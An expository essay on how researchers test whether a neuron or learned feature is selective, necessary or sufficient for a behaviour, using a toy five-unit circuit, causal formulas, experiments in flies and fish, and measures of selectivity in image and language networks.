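# Selectivity, Necessity and Sufficiency: Three Different Claims About a Neuron's Role

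## Three claims about a neuron, shown in a five-unit circuit

Researchers often explain what a part of a brain or an artificial neural network does by describing it as selective, necessary or sufficient. A neuron is selective if it responds more to one kind of input than to others. It is necessary for a behaviour if removing its contribution impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour. The phrase "a face neuron" could refer to any of the three. Each property needs its own experiment, and a neuron can have any one of them without the other two.

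### Units, and what an experimenter can do to them

A biological neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells and, when those signals are strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse to its targets. An artificial neuron is a number that a computer program calculates by adding up other numbers, each multiplied by a weight set in training, and passing the sum through a simple function. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often prefer to work with learned features, because a single artificial neuron in these models may respond to several unrelated things. They obtain the features from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. In the usual method, described by Zhao (2026) in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the autoencoder takes the list of activity values a at one point in the model and rewrites it as a much longer list of coefficients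 z, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds a by adding up fixed directions d, each scaled by its coefficient. Training penalises rebuilding errors and large coefficients. Each direction dⱼ is a candidate feature, and zⱼ is its activity. Zhao regards the result as a proposal about the model that still needs testing. For instance, if two concepts always occur together, this kind of training cannot reliably separate them. In this section, "unit" means a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or a learned feature.

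An experimenter can record a unit's activity, remove its contribution, or activate it. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* (Swanson, Chin and colleagues, 2022) surveys the tools for doing this in living brains. Researchers can record activity with electrodes or with proteins that signal it by glowing, kill a chosen type of cell, or turn chosen cells up or down with light (optogenetics) or a drug (chemogenetics). In an artificial network, these operations consist of reading and overwriting numbers. Zhao writes the removal of a feature, or ablation, as zⱼ ← 0, and its activation, or steering, as a ← a + αdⱼ, where α sets the strength.

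*ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simulated networks whose wiring follows maps of real nervous systems, distinguishes between removing a neuron by clamping it at zero, by blocking its outgoing synapses, and by deleting it, and warns that the consequences differ. Here, removing a unit means holding it at zero.

Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019), in *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, tested all three claims in one brain region. They held zebrafish larvae in gel with the eyes and tail free, showed them small moving spots that resemble prey, and recorded from about 181,000 neurons in eight fish. A larva swings both eyes inwards when it begins to hunt. Four clusters of cells were active at the start of a hunt and nearly silent when the same spots did not provoke one. Many of these cells lay in the pretectum, just in front of the fish's main visual centre. Using light to activate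 a single pretectal neuron could set off a hunting sequence with no prey in view. When the researchers killed the pretectal group with a laser, the larvae became worse at catching live prey. The claim that these neurons control hunting therefore combines evidence of sufficiency from single cells, evidence of necessity from a group, and selectivity for an act of the animal rather than for something it sees.

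### The claims as formulas

Write S = 1 when a stimulus is present and S = 0 when it is absent, X for the activity of a unit, and Y = 1 when the behaviour occurs. For units that are either on (1) or off (0), the claims become three differences:

Selectivity(X) = mean(X | S = 1) − mean(X | S = 0)

Necessity(X) = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 1, do(X = 0))

Sufficiency(X) = P(Y = 1 | S = 0, do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)

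Selectivity is a comparison of the unit's activity across inputs, without reference to the behaviour. To test necessity, the experimenter removes the unit in a situation where the behaviour normally occurs and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. To test sufficiency by activation, the experimenter forces the unit on in a situation where the behaviour normally does not occur and measures how much of it appears. Logicians use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently. On the textbook account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, one condition is necessary for another exactly when the other is sufficient for it.

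The notation do(X = 0), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter sets X to 0 regardless of the unit's inputs. This intervention differs from observing trials on which the unit happened to be off, because whatever kept it off on those trials may also have changed the behaviour. When the experimenter turns the unit off, its inputs no longer determine its state, so any resulting change in the behaviour must come through the unit.

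An example in the encyclopedia entry makes the same point without neurons. "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar" could be true because her contributions make seminars good, or because she is good at spotting good seminars and sits quietly at the back. Her presence helps explain why the seminar was good in the first case, but is only evidence that it was good in the second. The attendance record would be the same in both cases, so one would have to send Solange to seminars she had not chosen to tell them apart.

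Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply Pearl's ranking of causal questions to language models, using the refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activity at some layer predicts refusal, a researcher may say that refusal can be decoded there, but not yet that the layer computes it. If changing the activity changes the rate of refusal, the researcher may say that this intervention has this effect under the tested conditions. It is harder to say what change in activity would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it complied. Joshi and colleagues place necessity at this highest level, as a claim about what would have happened on a given input without the component. This is easier to study in an artificial network than it sounds, since one can often run the identical prompt again with the unit set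 to zero. But as they note, one must still decide what to hold fixed while the unit is off. The necessity formula above averages over trials and holds only the stimulus fixed.

### The circuit

Suppose a stimulus drives three units, A, B and C. A fourth unit, D, is always on. A fifth, E, is normally silent. The behaviour occurs when D is on and at least one of A, B and E is on:

Y = D and (A or B or E)

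C's output does not affect the behaviour. When the stimulus is present, A, B, C and D are on and the behaviour occurs. When it is absent, only D is on and the behaviour does not occur. A recording of this circuit can show only these two situations. The table gives the three differences for each unit, and for A and B treated as one unit.

| Unit | Selectivity | Necessity | Sufficiency by activation |
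|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| D | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| E | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| A and B together | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

**A** responds to the stimulus, and forcing it on without the stimulus produces the behaviour. Removing it does nothing, because B is still on. The zero in A's row therefore depends on B. If an experimenter removed B first, A would be necessary, with a score of 1, although A itself had not changed. *The archerfish predictive C-start* reports something similar in fish, which still make some equally fast and powerful escape bends after an experimenter destroys the Mauthner neuron, a cell that seems built to trigger them. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the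 general pattern for an idealised network. When switching the signal in any one of several components is enough to flip a decision, removing any one of them does not flip it.

**C** is the unit most likely to mislead an observer, because its activity matches A's on every trial. Suppose the stimulus appears on half the trials. Then P(Y = 1 | C = 1) = 1, because the behaviour occurs whenever C is on. But P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) = ½, the rate at which the stimulus appears, because forcing C on changes nothing else. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, describe the same problem with a person deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity may spill over from the brain area that registers ripeness into another area that plays no part in registering ripeness or making the decision. The second area then carries information about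 both the apple and the decision. Pohl and colleagues conclude that no amount of observation can rule out an unobserved common cause, and that intervening on the neural response itself, with the stimulus and task unchanged, gives strong evidence that the brain uses that response.

**D** is always on, so a search for units that respond to the stimulus will miss it. Removing it stops the behaviour, but forcing it on changes nothing because it is already on.

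Whether a removal test detects D depends on the value that replaces its activity. Replacing it with zero stops the behaviour, but replacing it with D's average activity, which is 1, changes nothing. Patching, which copies a unit's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, also changes nothing, because D has the same value with and without the stimulus. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a language-model example. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will pick out parts that handle the two leaders but miss a part that settles, for both sentences, that the answer is a country. They count this as an advantage, since it lets a researcher hold fixed everything but the difference under study. But it would badly mislead a researcher testing whether D is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional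 Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* traces such disagreements to the quantities that govern the two tests. Patching depends on how far a component's activity differs between the two inputs, which for D is 0, while removal depends on how active the component is on the input at hand, which for D is 1.

Neither recording nor removal detects **E**, since it is off with or without the stimulus. Only activation does, and it reveals a route that the circuit could use to produce the behaviour but does not use in response to this stimulus. Zhao has the same reservation about steering in general, since pushing a feature up may bypass the computation that would normally have created it.

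### What sufficiency leaves standing

A's sufficiency score is 1 only because D is on. If A is forced on while D is held at zero, the behaviour does not occur. The same goes for E. An experimenter who activates a unit in an intact system relies on the rest of the system without measuring it, so the claim "activating A produces the behaviour" should be qualified with "when D is on", even if nobody has discovered D yet.

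The philosopher J. L. Mackie, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed that a cause is at a minimum an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Unit A fits this definition. A and D together are sufficient for the behaviour, and A is a necessary part of that pair, but the pair itself is unnecessary because B and D together would also produce the behaviour.

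Another test is also called sufficiency, but it gives a different result for A. In this test, sufficiency in isolation, the experimenter keeps only the chosen units and replaces the activity of all the others with reference values, instead of activating a unit in an intact system. *ApproxBrain* uses this method, retaining chosen neurons, clamping the rest at zero, and testing whether the simulated network still performs. If only A is kept in the five-unit circuit, the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour, because D is also set to zero. If A and D are both kept, the behaviour survives. The result also depends on the reference value, since A passes alone if D is replaced with its average activity rather than zero. *ApproxBrain* accordingly treats a sufficiency result as applying only to the full specification of the test, including the model, the behaviour, the type of intervention and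 the measure of success.

### Pairs, gates and groups

A and B as a pair pass all three tests. Both respond to the stimulus, removing both stops the behaviour, and forcing both on produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda would call the pair an OR gate, in contrast to an AND gate, whose output needs both inputs. If the behaviour here required A and B together, each would be selective and necessary, but neither would be sufficient alone. Heimersheim and Nanda's two directions of patching can tell these gates apart. Copying a unit's normal activity into a run where the behaviour is absent tests whether that unit can restore it, which identifies each input of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate. Copying disrupted activity into a normal run tests whether the unit is needed, which identifies only the inputs of the AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that,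 for whole circuits, interventions that break a behaviour cannot recover complete OR gates and interventions that restore it cannot recover complete AND gates. Someone who runs only one kind of test will therefore miss units, and which ones they miss depends on the wiring they are trying to discover.

In an all-or-nothing circuit, a unit that is both necessary and sufficient by the formulas above must also be selective. Removing a unit can change the behaviour only if the unit was on when the stimulus was present, and activating it can change the behaviour only if it was off when the stimulus was absent. This rule can fail when activity comes in degrees. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever the stimulus (0 or 1) plus a unit's activity reaches 2, and the unit's activity stays at 1 with or without the stimulus. Removing the unit stops the behaviour, and raising its activity to 2 produces the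 behaviour without the stimulus, but the unit is not selective. The activity of real neurons and features comes in degrees, so their scores can also fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A group that passes all three tests may still contain members that do nothing. Adding C to the pair of A and B, for example, leaves the scores unchanged. The group of A and D is necessary because of D, sufficient because of A, and half as selective as A alone if their activity is averaged, though neither unit has all three properties. Results for a group therefore don't necessarily apply to its individual members.

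*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested groups of filters, the pattern-detecting units of an image-recognition network, chosen largely for their selectivity to one of ten classes of object. Ablating the chosen filters cut the network's accuracy from 100 to 61.7 per cent, while ablating random filters cut it by only 3.6 points. Amplifying the chosen filters also switched the network's answer to the target class far more often than amplifying random ones did. These results are good evidence that the groups are necessary and sufficient to a considerable degree, but they don't show which individual filters are necessary, which are sufficient, and which are only selective.

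In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that a group of 12 selected neurons could shift a model's answer, that a handful of them was usually enough, and that in many cases two separate parts of the group could each do it, as A and B can. It also included a group that outperformed random neurons but showed no sign of carrying anything specific to the questions asked. Its recommendations include reporting how small the sufficient subsets are and comparing each group with another chosen for similar content. Those controls would have shown that C is a passenger.

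### Why people run the claims together

Much of the confusion comes from picturing a simpler circuit, a chain in which a stimulus drives one unit and that unit alone drives a behaviour. The unit in that chain is selective, necessary and sufficient, so anyone picturing a chain will take a strong response as evidence of function. Adding a backup like B or a bystander like C breaks this equivalence, but the recordings don't reveal it. The order of research adds to the mistake, because researchers usually find a unit by looking for a strong response and name it after whatever triggers it. By the time somebody removes or activates the unit, its name already suggests a function.

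Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often a paper's wording goes further than its experiments. They compared the verbs in 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models with what each paper's method could establish, and found that a reader could take roughly half the claims to assert more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how they assigned causal strength to words such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some specialists may use with no causal meaning. They blame unsettled vocabulary rather than bad findings, which seems fair. In the five-unit circuit, "C encodes the stimulus" is true, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that C helps to produce the behaviour.

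## Wording the claim before testing it

Neuroscientists have argued in print about this vocabulary, especially the phrase "necessary and sufficient". According to Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), the phrase appears in about 3,500 papers a year across genetics, cell biology and neuroscience. The argument matters to experimenters because the wording of a claim determines which experiment could show it to be false.

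### The logician's phrase and the laboratory's

In logic, "necessary and sufficient" states an equivalence. Nature gives the example "I'll pay for lunch if, and only if, you pay for breakfast". Your paying for breakfast is then necessary and sufficient for my paying for lunch, and anyone who knows whether one of us paid can infer whether the other did. In this sense, "neuron N is necessary and sufficient for feeding" means that the animal feeds whenever N is active and never otherwise. No set of experiments could establish that, because they would have to rule out every other route to feeding.

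Geneticists mean something weaker, as Anderson and Sternberg (2019) explain in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*. For about 70 years they have called a gene necessary for a process if disabling the gene stops the process. They call it sufficient if extra activity of the gene makes the process happen to excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not. Neuroscientists borrowed both words once they could silence and activate neurons.

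Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, call this borrowing a logical error that has misled research. One of their examples is *eyeless*, a gene that fruit flies need to form a retina. Biologists often describe it as necessary and sufficient for retinal development, although the retina also needs other genes. They object most to "sufficient". In a passage quoted in Neurocritic's blog post *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, they accept that activating a single neuron may be enough to trigger an effect but deny that it is enough to carry it out. They propose "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, but would prefer that biologists drop such phrases and state the limits of each experiment.

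Anderson and Sternberg, a neuroscientist and a geneticist, reply that the phrase summarises the results of two experiments and is not a definition. Calling gene *a* sufficient for a process does not imply that the process occurs wherever *a* is active, or that no other gene could produce it. They add that nobody who calls a gene sufficient means that a piece of DNA would produce the process in a test tube of water. They regard the new words as another shorthand.

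The two pairs of authors therefore agree about what the experiments can establish but disagree about how readers understand the phrase. Anderson and Sternberg's only evidence on this is their own experience that outsiders either understand it or ask what it means.

In *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2022) traced the wiring in fruit flies from the sugar-sensing cells to the muscles that extend the proboscis, the tube through which the fly feeds. They write in the abstract that "most neurons in this pathway are necessary and sufficient for proboscis extension". They activated twelve types of neuron, one type at a time, and ten made the fly extend its proboscis. Silencing reduced the response to a weak sugar solution for six types, but for only two when they doubled the concentration. Silencing a single type never abolished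 the response. A reader of the abstract could not guess that "necessary" means a partial loss that mostly disappears when the food is sweeter.

"Indispensable" would not have helped, since the flies managed without each of these cell types. It also fails for the Mauthner cell of fish, one of the Yoshiharas' own examples, because fish still make some fast escapes without it. Nature reports their complaint that the strict phrase has kept researchers from recognising this cell as the kind of neuron that commands a behaviour. "Inducing" is better than "sufficient" because it describes something the experimenter set off, without suggesting that the neuron does the rest alone.

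### Sufficient given what?

In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter in 2025, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that "sufficiency is always a conditional claim". Her example is a brainstem structure that researchers have called sufficient for the cries of mice. A mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry, but she concedes that a paper need not mention them. She is concerned with conditions inside the brain. Neuromodulators, chemicals that can drastically change how a circuit functions, act on the cells between the activated area and the muscles, and the experimenter usually hasn't measured their state. The behaviour depends on several conditions that are sufficient only together, and neuroscientists almost never know all of them.

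This is the strongest point in the dispute, and it answers the remark about the test tube. Readers can assume working lungs without being told, but they cannot infer a chemical state that nobody recorded. Lindsay also argues that these claims treat a behaviour as a thing when it is a process, and that researchers should put their effort into models that reproduce the whole system. That preference is reasonable, but it does not follow from the fact that sufficiency is conditional. She worries that slightly different experiments yield different verdicts about the same neurons, but many of those verdicts would prove compatible if each were stated with its conditions.

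Negative results also depend on the conditions tested. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017), a review of memory research, discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that animals do not need it to retrieve a memory, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. Anyone who had relied on those studies alone might never have tried activating it. The review recommends describing a brain area as dispensable under a defined set of conditions, which leaves open whether it matters under others.

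### Fuel and accelerator

Yoshihara and Yoshihara also doubt that a removal experiment reveals much when it does have an effect. An animal that stops fighting after losing neurons that control its legs may simply have become less energetic. Anderson and Sternberg accept that this can happen, and address it with a distinction from genetics. A component is permissive if the process requires it but more of it does not enhance the process, and instructive if changing its activity changes the process. Petrol is permissive for a car, which goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank, while the accelerator is instructive. Removing either one stops the car, so telling them apart also requires an experiment that turns the component up. In the five-unit circuit, the always-on unit D is permissive, like the petrol.

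The distinction is useful, but the test for it can go wrong in two ways. An instructive unit can look permissive if its effect is already at its maximum, because activating it further does nothing, like pressing an accelerator that is already on the floor. A unit can also look instructive when its effect is indirect. If some neurons raise an animal's general level of excitement, activating them may well increase fighting, along with running and feeding. Anderson and Sternberg leave the question of whether a role is direct to further experiments, which in the excitement case would have to check what else changed.

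### Command neurons

The attempt to pin this vocabulary down is more than 40 years older than the recent dispute. In the 1970s, neurobiologists who worked on crayfish, sea slugs and other invertebrates used "command neuron" for a cell that evoked a behaviour when an experimenter stimulated it. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, objected that the term implied a role in normal behaviour, which stimulation alone does not demonstrate. They proposed to reserve it for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient for the initiation of a given behaviour, and set out three steps for showing this:

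1. Record how the neuron responds while the animal receives a given stimulus and performs a well-specified behaviour.
2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the behaviour.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour occurs.

This is an early case of researchers asking for recording, removal and activation together, and the steps depend on one another. For example, the "normal pattern" in step 3 is known only from the recording in step 1.

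In *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990), they trace the problem to their own work on a giant cell in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The cell connects to very many others and looked like an ideal command neuron, but stimulating it never evoked a behaviour. Stimulation altered activity that was already under way, and had little or no effect unless other neurons were active. Other researchers reported that the corresponding cells in related species could evoke behaviour, and some called the *Aplysia* cell a command neuron too.

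In their 1978 paper, Kupfermann and Weiss call a group of neurons a command system if the group meets the criteria as a whole but its members do not. Its members are command elements if firing them produces part of the behaviour, and modulatory elements if they produce nothing alone but alter what the others produce. Antinucci and colleagues use this looser category for the zebrafish neurons that start a hunt, noting that single cells in larger nervous systems are unlikely to pass the removal test because other cells can compensate for their loss. Even for the group, their removal result is weaker than the 1978 criteria require, because the larvae still hunted, though less well.

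Few neurons meet the strict standard. Neurocritic reports that the Yoshiharas count three, one each in a lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly.

### A candidate in the fruit fly

Flood, Iguchi and colleagues (2013), in *A single pair of interneurons commands the Drosophila feeding motor program*, began with no particular neuron in mind. Their team included Motojiro Yoshihara, later an author of the 2018 objection. They screened 835 strains of fruit fly. In each strain, they could put a temperature-sensitive channel into a different set of neurons and activate those cells by changing the temperature. When warmed, flies of one strain repeatedly made feeding movements. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers activated small random subsets of that strain's marked cells in 1,243 flies and examined the brains of the 40 that extended the proboscis most often. One cell type stood out, with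 one cell on each side of the brain. They named it Fdg, for "feeding".

They then did all three kinds of test. Sugar on the mouthparts raised the activity of the Fdg neurons in starved flies but not in fed ones. When they heated a single Fdg neuron with a laser, the fly extended its proboscis towards that neuron's side and began the pumping movements of swallowing, whereas heating a neighbouring cell caused neither. Killing both Fdg neurons eliminated the response to a strong sugar solution. When they killed only one, the fly extended its proboscis towards the opposite side.

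Anderson and Sternberg point out that activating one cell and silencing two are different manipulations, so no single cell has certainly passed both tests. They are right if the behaviour is extending the proboscis at all, since one neuron can start it and only the loss of both prevents it. But if the behaviour is extending the proboscis towards one side, both tests can be done on the same cell. Activating the left cell pulls the proboscis to the left, and killing it removes that pull, leaving the right cell to steer. One cell then passes both tests for a narrower behaviour. Heating still falls short of the third criterion of 1978, because it drives the cell without reproducing its normal firing pattern.

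Of the three findings from 2013, only the activation result clearly held up, as Shiu and colleagues also found that activating Fdg evokes extension. The removal result is less secure than it looked. When Shiu and colleagues used light to silence neurons in the third layer of the pathway, where their wiring map places Fdg, the flies responded to sugar as before. Their sugar solution was eight times weaker than the one Flood and colleagues used, but that does not obviously explain the conflict, because in the second layer, silencing individual neuron types had less effect when the sugar was stronger. The light may have silenced the cells only partly, or the laser used in 2013 may have damaged more than its target, although Flood and colleagues also killed a neighbouring cell as a control and saw no effect. The recordings conflict too, because in the later study Fdg responded to direct activation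 of the sugar-sensing cells but not to sugar on the proboscis.

### INUS conditions

Mackie's definition of a cause, from the previous section, goes by the acronym INUS, for insufficient, necessary, unnecessary and sufficient. The Fdg neuron illustrates all four terms. On the wiring map, its signal reaches the proboscis muscles through other cells, so the neuron alone is insufficient to extend the proboscis. The active neuron, those cells and working muscles together form a package that is sufficient. The neuron is a necessary part of this package, because the remaining parts stay idle without it. The package itself is unnecessary, because the map also contains routes from earlier neurons to the muscles that bypass Fdg. Epidemiologists use a similar scheme for diseases with several contributing causes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In an experiment, a positive result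 from either removing or activating a unit shows that it is a necessary part of some sufficient package. With removal, the package includes the stimulus and everything else the stimulus drives. With activation, it includes only what was already in place without the stimulus, so the unit may have quite different partners in the two cases.

### Two tests called sufficiency

According to Lindsay, neuroscientists usually demonstrate sufficiency by over-activating a component, or by removing it and putting it back, and then looking for the function. Both methods leave the rest of the brain alone. Researchers who study artificial networks often mean instead that a component is sufficient in isolation, with the rest of the network set to reference values. This is close to a reading that Anderson and Sternberg said no biologist intends, in which a piece of DNA would be sufficient by itself in a test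 tube of water.

Activation tests whether a unit can trigger the behaviour with the help of an intact system. Isolation lets the units respond to the input as usual and tests whether the behaviour needs anything outside them. Unit A in the five-unit circuit could pass the first test and fail the second. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a group of units in a language model copies a name from the prompt into the answer. The model may still answer correctly with only that group working, which would make the group sufficient in isolation. But raising the group's activity on a prompt that contains no name would not make the model produce the right one, because there is nothing to copy. The claim "These units are sufficient for naming the person" would therefore be true if tested by isolation and false if tested by activation.

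### A form for the claim

To be tested or replicated, a claim must specify the unit or set of units, the behaviour and how to measure it, the inputs, the state of the rest of the system, and the size of the effect. The results of Flood and colleagues let us split the claim "Fdg neurons are necessary and sufficient for feeding" into two claims.

| Entry | Removal | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or set | Both Fdg neurons, killed with a laser | One Fdg neuron, heated with a laser |
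| Behaviour and measure | Extension of the proboscis | Extension of the proboscis and its direction; pumping |
| Inputs | 400-millimolar sucrose on the mouthparts | Heat to the cell in place of sugar |
| Rest of the system | Starved fly, other neurons intact | Fly held under a microscope, other neurons intact |
| Size of effect | Response eliminated | Extension towards the heated cell's side, with pumping |

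Starved flies without either Fdg neuron did not extend the proboscis to strong sugar, and heating one Fdg neuron made a fly extend it to that side and pump. "Feeding" now means only movements of the proboscis and the pump, and the units no longer match between the columns, which illustrates Anderson and Sternberg's doubt. Shiu and colleagues' null result differs in two entries of the removal column, the sugar concentration and the way the cells were disabled. A laboratory that wanted to settle the conflict would vary those entries one at a time.

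For an artificial network, the entry for the unit has to specify the value that replaces its activity, because that value decided the result for unit D. The entry for the rest of the system has to say whether later parts of the network recalculate their activity after the change or stay frozen at their original values. If the claim is one of sufficiency in isolation, that entry also has to list the reference values for everything outside the chosen set.

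## Measuring what a unit responds to

Selectivity is the easiest of the three claims to test, because the experimenter only has to record the unit's activity. The experimenter chooses a set of inputs, records the activity on each, computes an index from the recordings, and checks the result on new inputs, including some of a very different kind. But researchers use the word "selective" for several quantities, and a unit can score near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

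### From recordings to an index

The choice of inputs limits what the experiment can find. A unit tested only on photographs of ten animals will seem to prefer one of the ten, whatever other inputs it responds to. A good test set includes varied examples of the suspected target, near misses that share some of its properties, and inputs the system usually receives.

The experimenter must also decide which number counts as the unit's response. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, studied image-recognition networks, in which a filter produces a separate value for each part of the picture. They averaged these values to get one response per image, averaged again over all the images in a class, and then computed the class selectivity index:

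SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean response to its preferred class, the one that drives it most, and μ_rest is its mean response to all the other classes. If no response is negative, the index ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

Suppose a unit's mean response is 3.0 to its preferred class and 1.0 to the rest. Its selectivity index is (3.0 − 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. A second unit, with mean responses of 0.02 and 0, has an index of 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.0. The second unit looks twice as selective, although its response to its preferred class is 150 times weaker. Dividing by the sum makes units with very different levels of activity comparable, but it hides whether a response is strong enough to affect anything else. Leavitt and Morcos add a ten-millionth to the denominator to keep the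 index defined for units that never respond, but this barely changes the second unit's index. Reporting the two means along with the index is safer.

Averaging over the other classes can also mislead. A unit that responds at 3.0 to both dogs and cats, and not at all to eight other classes, has an index of 0.8, although it does not distinguish dogs from cats. A unit that responds at 3.0 to five of ten classes and at 0 to the other five has an index of only 0.38, although its activity divides the classes exactly in half. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit with some information about many classes will get a low score.

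The index also has an upward bias, because the experimenter picks the preferred class after seeing the data. Suppose a unit's true mean response is 1.0 for each of ten classes, but by chance one class averages 1.2 in the sample while the whole set still averages 1.0. The index is then about 0.1. Fixing the preferred class and recomputing the index on fresh inputs removes this bias, because a chance preference should average out to zero there.

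### Discriminability

The index depends only on means. It ignores how much the response varies from one input to the next, so it does not show whether an observer could tell from a single response which kind of input was present. Two standard measures of discriminability do. The first is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the mean responses to targets and to other inputs, divided by the typical spread σ within each group:

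d′ = (μ_target − μ_other) / σ

For the unit with means of 3.0 and 1.0, a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4, and the two sets of responses hardly overlap. A spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1, and they overlap heavily. The class selectivity index is 0.5 in both cases.

The second measure is the area under the ROC curve, often written AUC or AUROC. The curve plots the share of targets that drive the unit's activity above a threshold against the share of other inputs that do, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen target produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen other input, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If both groups of responses follow bell curves with the same spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an area of 0.76 and a d′ of 4 to more than 0.99.

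The area also distinguishes between two ways the weak unit with the index of 1.0 could have a mean of 0.02. If the unit responds at 0.02 to every preferred input, the area is 1. If it responds at 2.0 to one preferred input in a hundred and not at all to the other ninety-nine, the area is 0.505, barely better than chance.

### Mean difference, precision and coverage

Neither d′ nor the ROC area depends on how common the target is, but what one can conclude when a unit fires depends on it heavily. (An artificial unit "fires" when its activity exceeds a chosen threshold.) Researchers use "selectivity" for at least three quantities:

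- **Difference in mean response** is mean(X | S = 1) − mean(X | S = 0), the formula applied earlier to the five-unit circuit.
- **Precision** is P(S = 1 | X = 1), the share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present.
- **Coverage** is P(X = 1 | S = 1), the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. Statisticians call it recall or sensitivity.

Consider a unit that fires on 99 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of other inputs, when one input in 10,000 is a target. A million inputs contain 100 targets, and the unit fires on 99 of them. It also fires on 9,999 of the 999,900 other inputs. Of its 10,098 firings, 99 are correct, so its precision is about 1 per cent. In general, if c is the coverage, f is the share of other inputs that fire the unit, and r is the base rate of the target, then

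Precision = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

In a test set with equal numbers of targets and other inputs, the same unit would have a precision of 99 per cent. Its ROC area is 0.99 in both settings. For half of its firings to be on targets at the real base rate, it would have to fire on only about one in 10,000 of the other inputs, a rate too low to confirm with a few hundred test examples. Its firing still raises the probability of a target almost a hundredfold, from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. The unit's high coverage would make it useful as a first filter or an alarm, but most of the inputs it flagged would be harmless.

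Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real unit with this problem. They recorded from AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising images, on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that drove one unit most strongly, 59 (98 per cent) were of Monarch butterflies. Its class selectivity index was 0.92. Earlier researchers had counted a unit as an "object detector" if more than 75 per cent of its 60 strongest images showed the same object, a test this unit passes easily. But the set contained 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies, so with the threshold set to admit only the top 60 photographs, the unit's coverage was 5 per cent. It did not respond at all to 72 of the butterflies.

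Lowering the threshold includes more butterflies but also more other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the largest gap between the share of butterflies above it and the share of other images above it. The gap was 0.82, so coverage must have been at least 82 per cent. But they report that more than 99 per cent of the images above this threshold were not Monarch butterflies. There were about 580 other images for every butterfly, so even a small share of them outnumbers the butterflies. No threshold they report gives the unit both high precision and high coverage.

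They conclude that the unit responds to some unidentified property that is more common in images of Monarch butterflies than in other images, and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. They concede that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of terminology. If researchers reported precision and coverage at a stated threshold, along with the base rate, readers could apply their own standard.

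### How labels go wrong

A label such as "Monarch butterfly" implies both coverage and precision, since a reader will assume the unit fires on Monarch butterflies and on little else. Large language models have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually give another language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it for a short description.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the risk with a unit that responds to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the dogs and the cat. The table shows scores for four possible labels. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the unit fire, divided by the number that do at least one.

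| Label | Precision | Coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

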